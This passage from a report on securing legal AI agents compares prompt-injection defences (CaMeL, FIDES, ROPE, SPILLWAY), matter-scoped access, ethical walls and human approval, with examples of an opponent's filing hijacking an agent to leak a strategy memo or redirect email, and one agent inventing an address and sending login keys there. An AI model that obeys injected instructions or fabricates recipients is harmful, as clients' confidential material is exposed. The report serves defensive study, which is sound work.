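| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Client-portal assistant that returns a link to an invoice | Mislead the choice, if it is in the user's own request |
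| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Emailing the day's hearing list to a partner | Rewrite the email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | First review of a discovery production | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | Summarising an opponent's letter | Distort the summary |
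| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | A request with several linked steps | Distort text that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model answers | Public intake chatbot | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

Map-reduce suits discovery particularly well. A separate model reads each letter and answers only one question, such as whether the letter mentions a defect. A cover letter that falsely calls some of the letters duplicates is never in that model's context, so it can't affect the answer. But a model reading one letter at a time may miss the importance of a short reply that makes sense only beside the letter it answers.

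Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, in which the planning model never receives the outside text. It gets a variable name, such as `$ADDRESS`, that it can use in a tool call. Ordinary software inserts the real value when it executes the call.

### CaMeL and the associate's email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. Its planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete program before any outside text arrives. For the associate, who wants a summary of the opponent's motion sent to her client, the program might look like this:

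```
client = contacts.find(matter="M-204", role="client")
motion = docket.fetch(matter="M-204", item="latest motion")
note   = reader("Summarise this motion briefly", motion)
email.send(to=client.email, body=note)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and records the origin of each value. The first line fetches the client's details from the firm's contact record, which outsiders can't edit. The second fetches the motion, and the interpreter records that it came from the opponent.

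In the third line, `reader` is a second model that has no tools. It receives the motion and returns a summary. The interpreter marks the summary as coming from the opponent too, because the motion could have influenced every word of it.

Before running the last line, the interpreter checks it against the firm's policy. The policy might require the recipient's address to come from the associate's request or the contact record, but allow the body to contain text from a public filing. This email meets both conditions, so the interpreter sends it.

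If the motion contains a claim that the client has a new email address, the reader may repeat it in its summary, but the program still takes the recipient from the contact record. If the motion contains a request for the firm's settlement memo, the reader may try to follow it, but it can only write text. The program has no code that opens the matter files, so the reader never receives the memo and can't quote it.

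A false response date in the motion can still get through, because the reader may copy it into the note and the policy allows the note to contain text from the filing. A stricter policy could require the body to come only from trusted sources, but then the agent could never send a summary of an opponent's filing.

### How labels spread

CaMeL's record of origins is a form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the labels usually describe integrity (whether the data is trusted) and confidentiality (whether it is secret).

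FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers, tracks both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe more detailed labels that list who may read a text and who could have written it. When software combines texts x and y, the new labels are:

readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x + y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Only people allowed to read both texts are allowed to read the result, and anyone who could have written either text may have influenced it. In the associate's case, the labels might spread as follows.

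| Text | Permitted readers | Possible writers |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy memo | Associate, partner, client | Partner |
| Opponent's motion | Anyone | Opposing counsel |
| Expert's draft report | Associate, partner, expert | Expert |
| Note combining the memo and the motion | Associate, partner, client | Partner, opposing counsel |
| Note combining all three | Associate, partner | Partner, opposing counsel, expert |

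Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the call and its parameters are trusted. The second, a confidentiality policy, allows the agent to send information only if every recipient may read it. Under the second policy, the agent could send the client the note that combines the memo and the motion, but couldn't post it in a chat channel with outside guests. If the agent added one sentence from the expert's draft, it could no longer send the client the note. Blocking the note may be correct, or somebody may have forgotten to list the client as a reader of the draft.

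The confidentiality policy limits where a hijacked agent can send information, but it doesn't prevent the hijack or cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. For example, if the agent looks up a company on a public docket only when the strategy memo names it as a possible defendant, the docket's operator could infer from the search that the company may be sued.

Applying one label to the whole context can make a policy too restrictive. Once an ordinary agent reads the motion, everything it writes next may reflect the opponent's text, so a strict integrity policy would block even an email to the client. FIDES keeps the planning model's context trusted by putting the motion in a variable before that model sees it. A separate model without tools can summarise the hidden text. FIDES hides only data that would change the context's label, so the planning model can still use trusted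 fields. The policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body of the email.

### Checking the destination instead

CaMeL and FIDES are designed to keep hostile text away from the planning model. Two systems from 2026 let the agent read more freely, but they check the values it uses when it acts.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a table of tools that can change something or send data out. For each tool, the table lists the parameters that could cause harm, such as a recipient or an account number. When a request arrives, a model called the router reads only trusted input and decides where each parameter's value may come from. The three trusted origins are the request itself, an authenticated source that the request names, and protected fields in the user's own records.

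The agent then chooses its own steps and can change its plan. Before each sensitive call, ordinary software checks that the proposed value appears in one of the permitted sources. Suppose the associate asks the agent to reply to the address in her expert's latest email. If the mail system has verified the sender, the agent can use an address from that message, but not one that appears only in the opponent's motion, however official it looks.

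*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) doesn't need a router to plan each task. It relies on tools usually returning identities in separate fields. An email has a sender field, for instance, while an injected instruction normally sits in the body. If the agent tries to use an address that the user didn't supply, SPILLWAY looks for it in one of these fields and normally refuses it if it also appears in free text. A few fixed rules allow other addresses that the user clearly meant. SPILLWAY also removes text that matches patterns for injected instructions, and a local model can approve some refused calls.

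This distinction is less reliable in litigation, because the attacker may be a regular correspondent. When opposing counsel sends an email, the mail system puts counsel's real address in the sender field, so SPILLWAY may accept it as a destination. Lim and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker was the sender. SPILLWAY blocked the one attack that had worked on the unprotected agent, but a single case is little evidence. A confidentiality label on the strategy memo would add protection, because opposing counsel isn't a permitted reader.

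### Security and completed work

The table gives the main results. The percentages come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the four systems.

| System and tester | Test and model | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, tested by He and colleagues | AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, four models | 0% | About 20% below an unprotected agent | About 5 times the tokens |
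| FIDES, tested by Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 0% after manual review | 50%, against 84% unprotected | Extra model calls, no total given |
| ROPE, tested by Ma and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | 36.7%, against 46.7% unprotected | One router call per task |
| SPILLWAY, tested by Lim and colleagues | AgentDojo, three models | 0% | 52.2%, against 54.0% unprotected | Under one model call and 0.5 seconds per task, measured on one model |

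CaMeL's results depend heavily on the task. Ma and colleagues found that it completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, which often require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. Both Ma and colleagues and He and colleagues were testing CaMeL as a rival to their own defences, so an independent comparison would be useful. But another team's test of altered parameters also found that CaMeL stopped nearly every attack and finished fewer than half of its ordinary tasks.

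The FIDES percentages in the table are plain averages over AgentDojo's four settings. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of policy checks, which completed only 42 percent. FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised its completion rate on travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent. Newer models may do better, but they were not tested here.

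FIDES's zero also has two caveats. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels relied on advance knowledge of the test. A firm wouldn't know the attacks in advance, though it could mark everything from outside as untrusted. The researchers also removed cases in which an injection changed only the wording of a message, without altering the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality. Such a change could still harm a client who relies on the message.

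Ma and colleagues tested ROPE with four agent models and found attack success rates of 0.2 to 0.3 percent on AgentDyn. The router was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the agents it protected. With Gemini-3-Flash as the router, the rate rose to 5.8 percent because the router relaxed too many rules. When Ma and colleagues prevented the cheaper routers from relaxing any default rule, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 15 to 18 percent of its tasks.

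Lim and colleagues also tested ROPE with the Opus router, and 4.4 percent of attacks succeeded in AgentDyn's shopping tasks. None succeeded against SPILLWAY in those tasks, and it completed more work under attack than ROPE did. SPILLWAY's filter for hostile text detects the wording that marks AgentDojo's standard injections, which would help it on AgentDojo. But the destination check doesn't depend on this filter, and it stopped every standard attack by itself on one of the three models.

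Attacks from an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against SPILLWAY 0.6 percent of the time. Lim and colleagues replayed prepared attacks instead of letting the attacker adjust them to SPILLWAY's responses, so an attacker who does adjust them might succeed more often.

### When a document decides the next step

Any of these systems can handle a request that names the action and the recipient. Requests such as "do what the client's email asks" are much harder, because the agent has to read the email before it can choose which tools to use. Costa and colleagues classed only 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-dependent in this way, compared with more than 40 percent of its banking and Slack tasks.

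One solution is to pass very little information from the document to the planner. Suppose the associate says, "If they want a hearing, ask the client to keep the date free." The planner can have the second model check whether the motion requests a hearing, and software can restrict the answer to yes or no. The opponent can still cause an unnecessary email or prevent a necessary one, but can't use that answer to request the settlement memo.

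A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information. A choice from eight listed actions carries three bits, because 2³ = 8, so the opponent has more influence but still can't add a ninth action. A free-text answer has no such limit. The FIDES design includes restricting answers to a fixed set of options, but Costa and colleagues left this out of the version they tested.

Hiding text can also make the planner guess. In one FIDES test, the user asked for a new password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner changed the password because one amount was large, without looking at the hidden description of the payment. Ma and colleagues found a worse case with PFI, another defence that masks untrusted text. The user asked the agent to send login keys to Alice Miller at the address in the inbox. PFI hid the address, so the agent invented one and sent the keys there, with no attacker involved.

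ROPE would allow the real address in that case, but it blocks a value that appears only in untrusted text. In another test, a user asked the agent to pay a genuine electricity bill, and ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. It would also block payment of an expert's invoice if the bank details appeared only in the invoice. A firm may welcome this as a guard against payment fraud, but someone would then have to confirm the account.

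Some requests give a document so much authority that checking where an instruction came from cannot separate an attack from the task. If an associate tells an agent to complete a to-do list that an opponent can edit, the opponent needs only to add an item. The defence by He and colleagues excludes such requests from its scope. A court's scheduling order is different because the lawyer must follow it. If the docket reliably records that the court filed the order, the software could trust it more than a party's filing. A system that labels the whole docket as one source could not make that distinction.

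### Who writes and maintains the rules?

All these systems need someone to decide which actions can cause harm. If ten connectors offer 12 tools each, someone must classify 120 tools. Some are easy to misclassify, such as a docket search, which seems read-only but sends its search terms outside the firm. ROPE always allows calls that its table treats as read-only, so a wrong entry could let data leak.

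For their tests, Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 prepare the tables, which they then reviewed. A supplier could do the same, but it would have to repeat the work when a connector changed. ROPE's guarantee doesn't cover parameters that the tables omit.

The connectors also have to pass on reliable information about where each document came from. Ma and colleagues say that many platforms record who wrote what, but that coverage is uneven. If iManage stores a letter under the associate's name because she uploaded it, the software needs another field to show that opposing counsel wrote it. Without that field, the software may treat the letter as hers.

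None of the tests of FIDES, ROPE and SPILLWAY included a dishonest connector. FIDES and ROPE assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and SPILLWAY assumes that a supplier doesn't put false values in identity fields. These designs therefore wouldn't have stopped the fake Postmark connector, which added its own recipient after the agent called it.

Labels also need exceptions, and too many exceptions make them useless. In a litigation file, most documents come from outside or quote something that did. If every summary inherits an untrusted label, the agent may soon be unable to do much with the summaries. Each new source can also shrink the group allowed to see the result, until only one or two people remain. In Costa and colleagues' test, a basic agent's success rate on Slack tasks fell from 93 to 20 percent when policy checks applied to everything in its context.

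A lawyer could review a document and mark it as trusted for a particular use. Costa and colleagues also mention using an injection detector to upgrade a document's label. That would save time, but the guarantee would depend on a detector that attackers can fool.

### False content remains

Even with ROPE, a hijacked agent can still do harm through permitted actions. Ma and colleagues examined 51 successful attacks across both benchmarks. In 23, the agent gave the user a harmful answer, such as recommending a hotel the attacker wanted to promote. In 21, it sent or posted harmful content through a permitted channel. In one of these, the user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent the colleague a phishing link from the article. In the other seven attacks, the user had let the agent take a sensitive parameter from untrusted text.

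The associate's risk can be partly reduced by not taking important facts from the motion. The program could fetch the response date from the firm's court calendar and let ordinary software place it at the top of the email. The summary might still contain the opponent's wrong date, but the client would see the conflict and could ask about it. This works only for facts that the firm holds in a separate, reliable record, so it won't correct a misleading account of a witness's evidence.

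### Which designs are in commercial use?

Legal products already have some of the simpler restrictions. Claude's drafts in Outlook and the edits that Microsoft's Legal Agent proposes both wait for a lawyer's approval, which limits property C in Meta's rule.

The papers on the more elaborate systems, FIDES, ROPE and SPILLWAY, report benchmark tests, and all three teams have published code, but the papers don't report results from a commercial legal product. Connector suppliers' assurances about permissions, ethical walls and logs don't make up for this missing evidence, because an agent can comply with all of those controls and still rely on an opponent's motion for a client's address.

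A firm can ask its supplier which software checks where a recipient's address came from, and then test that check. It creates a test matter with a fictional client, adds a filing that gives a false address under the firm's control, and asks the agent to email the client a summary. If the email goes to the false address, the product lacks an effective check. An email to the right address doesn't show that the check works, because the model may have ignored the false address that time. The firm should therefore also ask the supplier to force a call to the email tool with the false address and show that the software refuses it.

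## How should access be divided between clients, matters and tools?

A firm can limit what a hijacked agent can send by checking where a recipient's address came from, and it can also limit what the agent can read. Suppliers of legal connectors promise that the agent sees only what the lawyer is allowed to see, but those permissions cover all of the lawyer's work, while most requests concern a single matter.

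Suppose the associate works on 12 matters with 4,000 documents each, and the motion concerns only one of them. An agent that runs on her permissions can open all 48,000 documents, including the 44,000 from other matters, and so can anyone who hijacks it. An ethical wall doesn't help here, because she belongs on all 12 teams. The agent could put one client's prices into a draft for another without failing a single permission check.

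Pereyra (2026), in *Agents and Ethical Walls*, published by Harvey, argues that agents make this gap more dangerous than chatbots did. An agent reviewing the buyer's promises in a purchase agreement might choose and fetch 50 documents by itself. He estimates that a junior associate reviews 30 to 50 documents a day, which gives a supervisor a realistic chance of noticing a conflict. An agent can process hundreds in minutes. He advises firms to ask suppliers whether the agent's access covers one matter or everything the user can open.

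### A credential for one matter

The firm can close most of this gap by limiting the agent's access before its first call. When the associate opens matter M-204, the agent's software requests a token that works only for M-204, and the document store rejects that token for files from any other matter. The software sets the matter number, so nothing in the motion can change it.

For stores that can't issue such a narrow token, the firm can put a small program, called a gateway, between the agent and the store. The gateway adds the matter number to every search and refuses documents from other matters. It still holds a token for all the associate's files, so it protects against a hijacked model but not against someone who steals that token. A separate account for each matter avoids this, but a firm with 2,000 open matters would have 2,000 accounts to manage.

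Neither method corrects bad filing. Pereyra notes that lawyers misfile documents and that an acquisition target can share a name with an existing client. If someone saves another client's memo in M-204, the agent can read it.

### Checking permission at the moment of retrieval

A search index holds copies of passages and may also hold copies of the lists of who can open each document. The copied lists can go out of date. Suppose a new conflict of interest arises at 9 a.m. and the document store immediately locks a lawyer out of a matter. If the index doesn't update its lists until midnight, her agent can still find passages from that matter for 15 hours.

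To prevent this, the software can use the index only to find likely passages, then check the lawyer's current permissions with the document store before it copies any of them into the model's context. A search that finds 20 passages from 12 documents would require 12 checks, which take a little time.

The software should also filter by matter in the search itself. According to yuch85, a tutorial site on legal software, ethical walls must apply to the database query and not only in the application. If the application only hides forbidden passages from the screen, the model may already have read them. If the search returns only the ten best results and the software filters them afterward, the lawyer gets nothing when all ten come from other matters, even though the eleventh might have answered her question.

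According to Pereyra, traditional document systems often "fail open" when they can't confirm a permission, which means they grant access and record it for later review. He recommends that agents fail closed by skipping the document and reporting the uncertainty. If an agent skips six letters without reporting it, a lawyer may treat the agent's chronology as complete.

An access check at retrieval doesn't remove what the agent has already read. A saved summary can carry a fact from one matter into another, even after the firm puts a wall between them. Pereyra says this would "unambiguously" contaminate the new work under current ethics rules. He cites the American Bar Association's model rules on confidentiality and conflicts, but no decision that applies them to an agent's memory. A firm can avoid the question by keeping a separate memory for each matter, with the same access list as that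 matter's files.

### Read-only access and separate sessions

An agent that can read a document doesn't necessarily need to change or share it. The firm can make connectors read-only by default and grant other functions, such as inviting users to a deal room, only for tasks that need them. The associate's agent needs somewhere to save its work, so the firm can let it write to one drafts folder that only she can open.

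Separate sessions keep untrusted documents away from private ones. An agent summarising an opponent's motion doesn't need the firm's files, so the software can give it only the motion. If the motion hijacks the model, that session contains no client secrets to steal. The summary should go to the associate, because passing it directly to another session could undo the separation.

Some requests need both kinds of document. If she wants to compare the motion with the firm's earlier brief, the software could open a session with only those two documents, keeping the settlement memo out of reach even though it belongs to the same matter. Someone has to choose the documents, though, which is practical for one brief but not for a search through hundreds of memos.

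### Recipients for each matter

If an agent can send messages, the last check is whether the recipient is on a list of approved addresses. Each matter should have its own list. The list for matter M-204 might contain six people. A firm-wide list of 3,000 client contacts would let the agent send one client's strategy memo to another client.

Opposing counsel are a difficult case because the firm has to write to them but must not send them its internal advice. The firm could leave them off the agent's list of permitted recipients and have a lawyer send those messages. If the agent only drafts emails, the mail system can run the same check when the lawyer presses send. This would also catch the lawyer's own mistakes.

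### How ethical walls reach an AI tool

An associate who changes firms may bring conflicts from her earlier work. OSB Professional Liability Fund's *Imputed Conflicts?* explains that the new firm must then screen her from the affected matter. Pereyra warns that a court can disqualify the whole firm if the screen fails.

Many large firms manage these walls in Intapp Walls, which records who may work on each matter. An AI tool with its own workspace needs the same information. Intapp gives the example of a lawyer who pulls matter documents into a shared AI workspace and invites a colleague who is walled off from the matter. The colleague can then read the documents in the workspace, even though the document system still blocks access to them.

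Harvey (2026) released a connector to Intapp Walls on 23 July. It copies the firm's ethical walls into Harvey and, according to the announcement, blocks access when it cannot confirm permission. Harvey's help pages describe narrower protection. *Ethical Walls* (2026) says users encounter walls only when they share content linked to a matter, and walls are "not implicated if nothing is shared". Harvey also doesn't control what users send by email or chat outside its product. Changes to a wall usually take effect within minutes, so the old permissions can still apply briefly.

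The connector's protection also depends on its settings. Harvey's *Setting Up Intapp Walls for AI (For Admins)* (2026) explains that enforcement is off until an administrator turns it on. Even then, linking content to a matter is optional unless the administrator turns on a second setting. That setting covers conversations, document vaults and review tables, but users can still share Spaces, Workflow Agents and Playbooks without a matter number, which leaves Harvey with no wall to apply.

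This connector would stop the leak in Intapp's example if the workspace had a matter number. The help pages don't describe a limit on what an agent can read while it works for a single lawyer. In March, Pereyra called for walls to apply whenever an agent retrieves documents, carries context forward or produces output. The July documentation mainly covers output. Harvey also plans to connect to iManage's security policies, again with a check when users share content.

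Legora's version may go further, but its status is less clear. In a press release of 25 August, Intapp (2026) said that Legora "will integrate" with Intapp Walls in phases, with availability still to come. The release includes the standard warning that unreleased features may never arrive. However, Intapp's *Supercharged AI for the practice of law* says, in the present tense, that the software screens every document retrieval and agent action before it happens. A firm should ask which parts it can use today. Even a check on every retrieval would leave the associate's 44,000 extra documents available if it tests only whether she may read them.

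Anthropic says its iManage and NetDocuments connectors respect those systems' permissions, but a National Law Review article points out that such controls do not cover files a firm keeps in SharePoint, Teams or network folders. The article has a commercial slant, since it recommends Intapp Walls and a paid adviser, but the gap affects any firm whose AI tool also searches those places.

None of these suppliers cites an independent test of its walls, but a firm can run a basic one itself. It sets up two dummy matters, each containing a different invented code word, and gives one account access to both. If the agent can find the second matter's code word while working on the first, the product is applying the user's permissions rather than the matter's. The firm can then wall the account off from the second matter and time how long the old permission lasts, as with a revoked token.

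### When Copilot ignored a label

Firms can also label individual emails and files as confidential and set an AI tool to exclude them. In Microsoft 365, a data loss prevention (DLP) policy can stop Copilot from using items with a chosen label. In early 2026 this control failed for some emails, and Copilot Chat summarised them.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's notice of 3 February (CW1226324). According to the notice, a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected. For a lawyer, these two folders are among the worst places for such a fault because they contain both sent and unfinished advice.

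Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault, according to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. But Microsoft later dated the problem to 21 January, and on 19 February it was still monitoring the fix's rollout to the remaining customers. Office 365 for IT Pros treats 21 January as the date of the first customer reports, but The Stack found it unclear whether customers complained or the fault began on that date.

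Microsoft told The Stack that the fault did not give anyone access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". That answers the concern that one employee could read another's email, but not the risk from a hijacked agent. The label could have reduced that risk by keeping the text out of Copilot. Because Copilot ignored the label, an attack like EchoLeak could have stolen more. No source reports that anyone used the fault in such an attack.

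After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot with a question about a labelled email on a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot responded that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. That is how the policy should work, though in a secret takeover even confirming that a project exists could matter.

Another recommendation is Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that removes chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot's view. It would give a firm a second barrier around files, but it wouldn't have protected these emails because they were in mailboxes. For its most sensitive matters, a firm may need to disconnect the mailbox from the agent.

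### Files that too many people can open

Permission checks also work only if the permissions are right. People Matters lists old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups as common reasons employees can open files they shouldn't see. Before AI tools, many of those files were safe in practice because nobody knew where to look. An agent can find them in response to an ordinary question.

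NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* warns that Copilot may show staff data they should not have access to, or did not know they could open. In some cases, the data could belong to another organisation on the same shared system. In Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, a worker reports opening Copilot, seeing HR folders and files with sensitive patient information, and immediately shutting it down.

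These sources show how oversharing happens, but not how common it is. Much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell a remedy. The joke in the title of *‘Every copilot pilot gets stuck in pilot’* (Goldman, 2025) is quoted from an executive at Varonis, a data-security company. People Matters quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, as saying that his industry had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to the wrong employees, but gives no count. Zenity quotes an unnamed drug company that found 2,000 agents and apps shared across its whole organisation, but that figure does not measure how many files were exposed.

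A law firm can measure its exposure better than most companies because its lawyers record their time by matter. It can compare the people who can open each matter with those who have billed time to it in the past year. If 300 people have access and nine of them billed time, most of the other 291 probably don't need it. Some will, such as records staff and the partner who supervises the client's account, so someone has to check the list before removing names.

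### The associate's paths after these limits

The associate's original set-up had 60 attack paths. The table applies the limits one at a time.

| Change | Sources | Private stores | Outlets | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 |
| Disconnect the mailbox and chat, and save a draft instead of sending | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Make the matter files read-only, which removes sharing links | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
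| Let her choose the filing, so the agent can't search the docket | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep outsiders' documents out of the matter store | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last change is easy to miss because the matter files are both a source and a private store. To leave only one source, the firm has to put its own work in a separate folder and give the agent only that folder.

With one filing, one matter store and two outlets, there are 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 paths for a leak. In both, the motion leads the agent to take something from the firm's work. The agent then puts it either in the draft, which the associate might send without noticing, or in a web address in the displayed answer. Showing web addresses only as plain text and loading no remote images largely closes the second path. For a simple summary of the motion, the agent needs no private store, so the count falls to 1 × 0 × 2 = 0, although a false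 date could still reach the client.

Limiting the agent to one matter means a successful attack can reach only one client's secrets. Counting the stores connected to the agent doesn't show this benefit, because a document system counts as one store whether the agent can open files for one client or twelve.

The restricted agent is also much less useful. It can't email the client or look up a question the client asked last week. It can't follow a citation to another filing on the docket, compare the motion with the opponent's discovery documents, post an update for the team or sort new enquiries overnight. The associate can make up for some of this herself, for example by pasting in the client's question, but any text she pastes from an outsider becomes another untrusted source.

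The largest loss from limiting an agent to one matter is probably access to the firm's past work for other clients. The National Law Review says that AI tools need broad access to a firm's information to give lawyers the best results, and an agent limited to one matter can't find a good argument from an old case. A bank of approved precedents would restore some of this access. If the bank held confidential terms, it would be a second private store and double the paths to four. If it also contained wording from counterparties, it would be a second source as well, doubling the paths again to eight.

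### Limit access or watch the agent?

Bargury doubts that restricting files can keep up with agents. According to People Matters, he told Fortune that keeping sensitive data out of their reach is "like playing a game of Whac-a-Mole". Agents work on behalf of users, run on their computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He argues that older permission systems relied on people giving up when information was hard to find, but agents don't get tired. His advice is to assume that an agent will find sensitive data and to "focus on detecting those activities and reacting fast".

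Pereyra and the National Law Review put access limits first. They argue that software must enforce a wall before the agent reads a document, because a lawyer can't supervise hundreds of retrievals. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Harvey and Intapp sell products that enforce walls, and Zenity, which announced $125 million in new funding, sells tools that monitor and control agents.

Their positions are closer than the Whac-a-Mole remark suggests. Bargury also recommends several layers of defence, and Enterprise Security Tech describes Zenity's own "hard boundaries", fixed rules that block an agent's action before it happens. Cloud Wars reports that Bargury favours a programme similar to corporate insider-threat programmes, starting by identifying which agents touch sensitive data.

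In *Move Fast and Break the Enterprise With AI*, Bargury (2024) asked whether unusual access can still help detect an attack when an AI tool acts as the user and reads everything she can open. If the associate's agent normally searches all 12 matters, a theft from one of them may look like a routine search. Even a quick alert may come after the agent has sent the memo.

Law firms have a stronger case than many companies for limiting access first. They already file documents and record time by matter, so they don't have to invent boundaries or decide on each file separately. Bargury's objection applies better to misfiled memos and forgotten SharePoint folders, which a matter boundary won't catch. Access limits also make detection easier. If an agent working on M-204 tries to open another client's files, the store blocks the request and the firm has a clear event to investigate. If the agent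 had the associate's full permissions, the same request would succeed and look like ordinary work.

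## What can human approval, logs and professional rules add?

An agent that can open only one client's matter can still draft an email that harms that client. In many products, the last check before the email is sent is a person who clicks "allow". How well this check protects the client depends on what the approval window shows and how many similar windows the person has already seen.

### What the approver needs to see

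Suppose the associate's agent has written the note to her client and needs her approval to send it. The prompt might show only that the agent is trying to send an email, and she approves it because she asked for one.

A useful approval window would show the full address of every recipient, including blind copies, and whether each address matches the matter's contact record. It would list every attachment and the documents the agent used to make it. For an edit, it would show the old and new text side by side. The software has to take these details from the tool call, because a hijacked model could describe its request as harmless. If the agent changes anything after the reviewer approves, the software should ask for approval again.

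Most products can't trace a tool call to the particular sentence that prompted it, but they can list the outside documents that were in the context and highlight any address or date that appears only in one of them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the history matters. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but an instruction injected into a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The final request looks acceptable because it names a permitted tool and an approved recipient. In the same way, an agent could include parts of the firm's strategy memo in a chronology for an outside expert.

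They tested four approval windows on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per window. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six malicious requests.

| What the window showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
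| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step may have made no difference, because the 95 percent interval for its effect runs from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best window, people approved nearly a quarter of the malicious requests.

### How often do people catch a bad action?

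In ordinary use, people who approve an agent's actions probably catch fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

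Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6 percent. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing approval prompts with its own check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a lawyer would. A lawyer may also recognise a wrong client's name faster than a programmer recognises a harmful command.

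*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much better rate among people outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who approved or refused each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the seven. Some of the gap between the studies may come from how often a refusal was needed, since more than a third of Yan's actions deserved one, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. In a law firm, the share of actions that deserve refusal would be far lower still.

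Yan's participants also tended to allow actions that looked helpful. Of the 34 who judged every action, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport, while only seven allowed a public post about the user's travels. For the same reason, users might approve an agent's offer to attach "the supporting memo" to a client email.

Participants who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data did worse, blocking about 20 percentage points less. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, which weakens the comparison. All the groups felt similarly in control, so lawyers' satisfaction with an approval system is poor evidence that it works.

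*Back to the Future*, from the US standards agency NIST, compares reflexive approval of an agent's actions to an attack in which a criminal sends login requests until the victim accepts one. It adds that such approval undermines accountability, because the click no longer shows that the person meant to authorise the action.

A firm should also find out whether its system defaults to approval prompts or automated checks. Anthropic announced on 22 October that automated checks would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed. A small firm on a Team plan may therefore get fewer approval prompts than it expected when it wrote its policy.

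### Which actions should wait for a person?

When there are fewer prompts, users can give each one more attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users who rejected a plan had evidently read it, though some surely had reasons unrelated to safety.

Whether an action can be undone is a sensible basis for deciding if it needs human approval. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an action, as well as whether it matched their request. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, the US National Security Agency wants human approval for high-impact steps such as deleting critical records or audit logs. It also wants designers and operators, never the agent, to decide which steps need approval.

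The table applies this to the associate's work, starting with the actions that are easiest to reverse. The allocation is a judgement, since nobody has tested it in a law firm.

| Action | What the firm can do afterwards | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Search one matter and answer on screen | Correct the answer | Agent alone |
| Save a new draft in her folder | Delete it | Agent alone |
| Edit a contract | Reject the tracked changes before signature | Associate, from a draft |
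| Post in team chat | Delete the post, though colleagues may have read it | Associate, from a draft |
| Email the client | Send a correction | Associate, from a draft |
| Delete a matter file | Restore it, if a separate backup exists | Associate and a second person |
| Email opposing counsel | Ask for deletion | Associate and a second person |
| Invite someone to a deal room or change permissions | Withdraw access, but not what they have read | Associate and a second person |

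LLRX is stricter about two of these actions, sending and deletion, and would prohibit agents from doing either autonomously. The table has the same effect, because a person must approve each one.

The second person should know the matter and open the attachments rather than rely on the agent's summary. If two people each caught 60 percent of bad actions independently, 16 percent would get past both. The real figure would be higher, because both might trust the same convincing draft and the second might trust the first person's approval.

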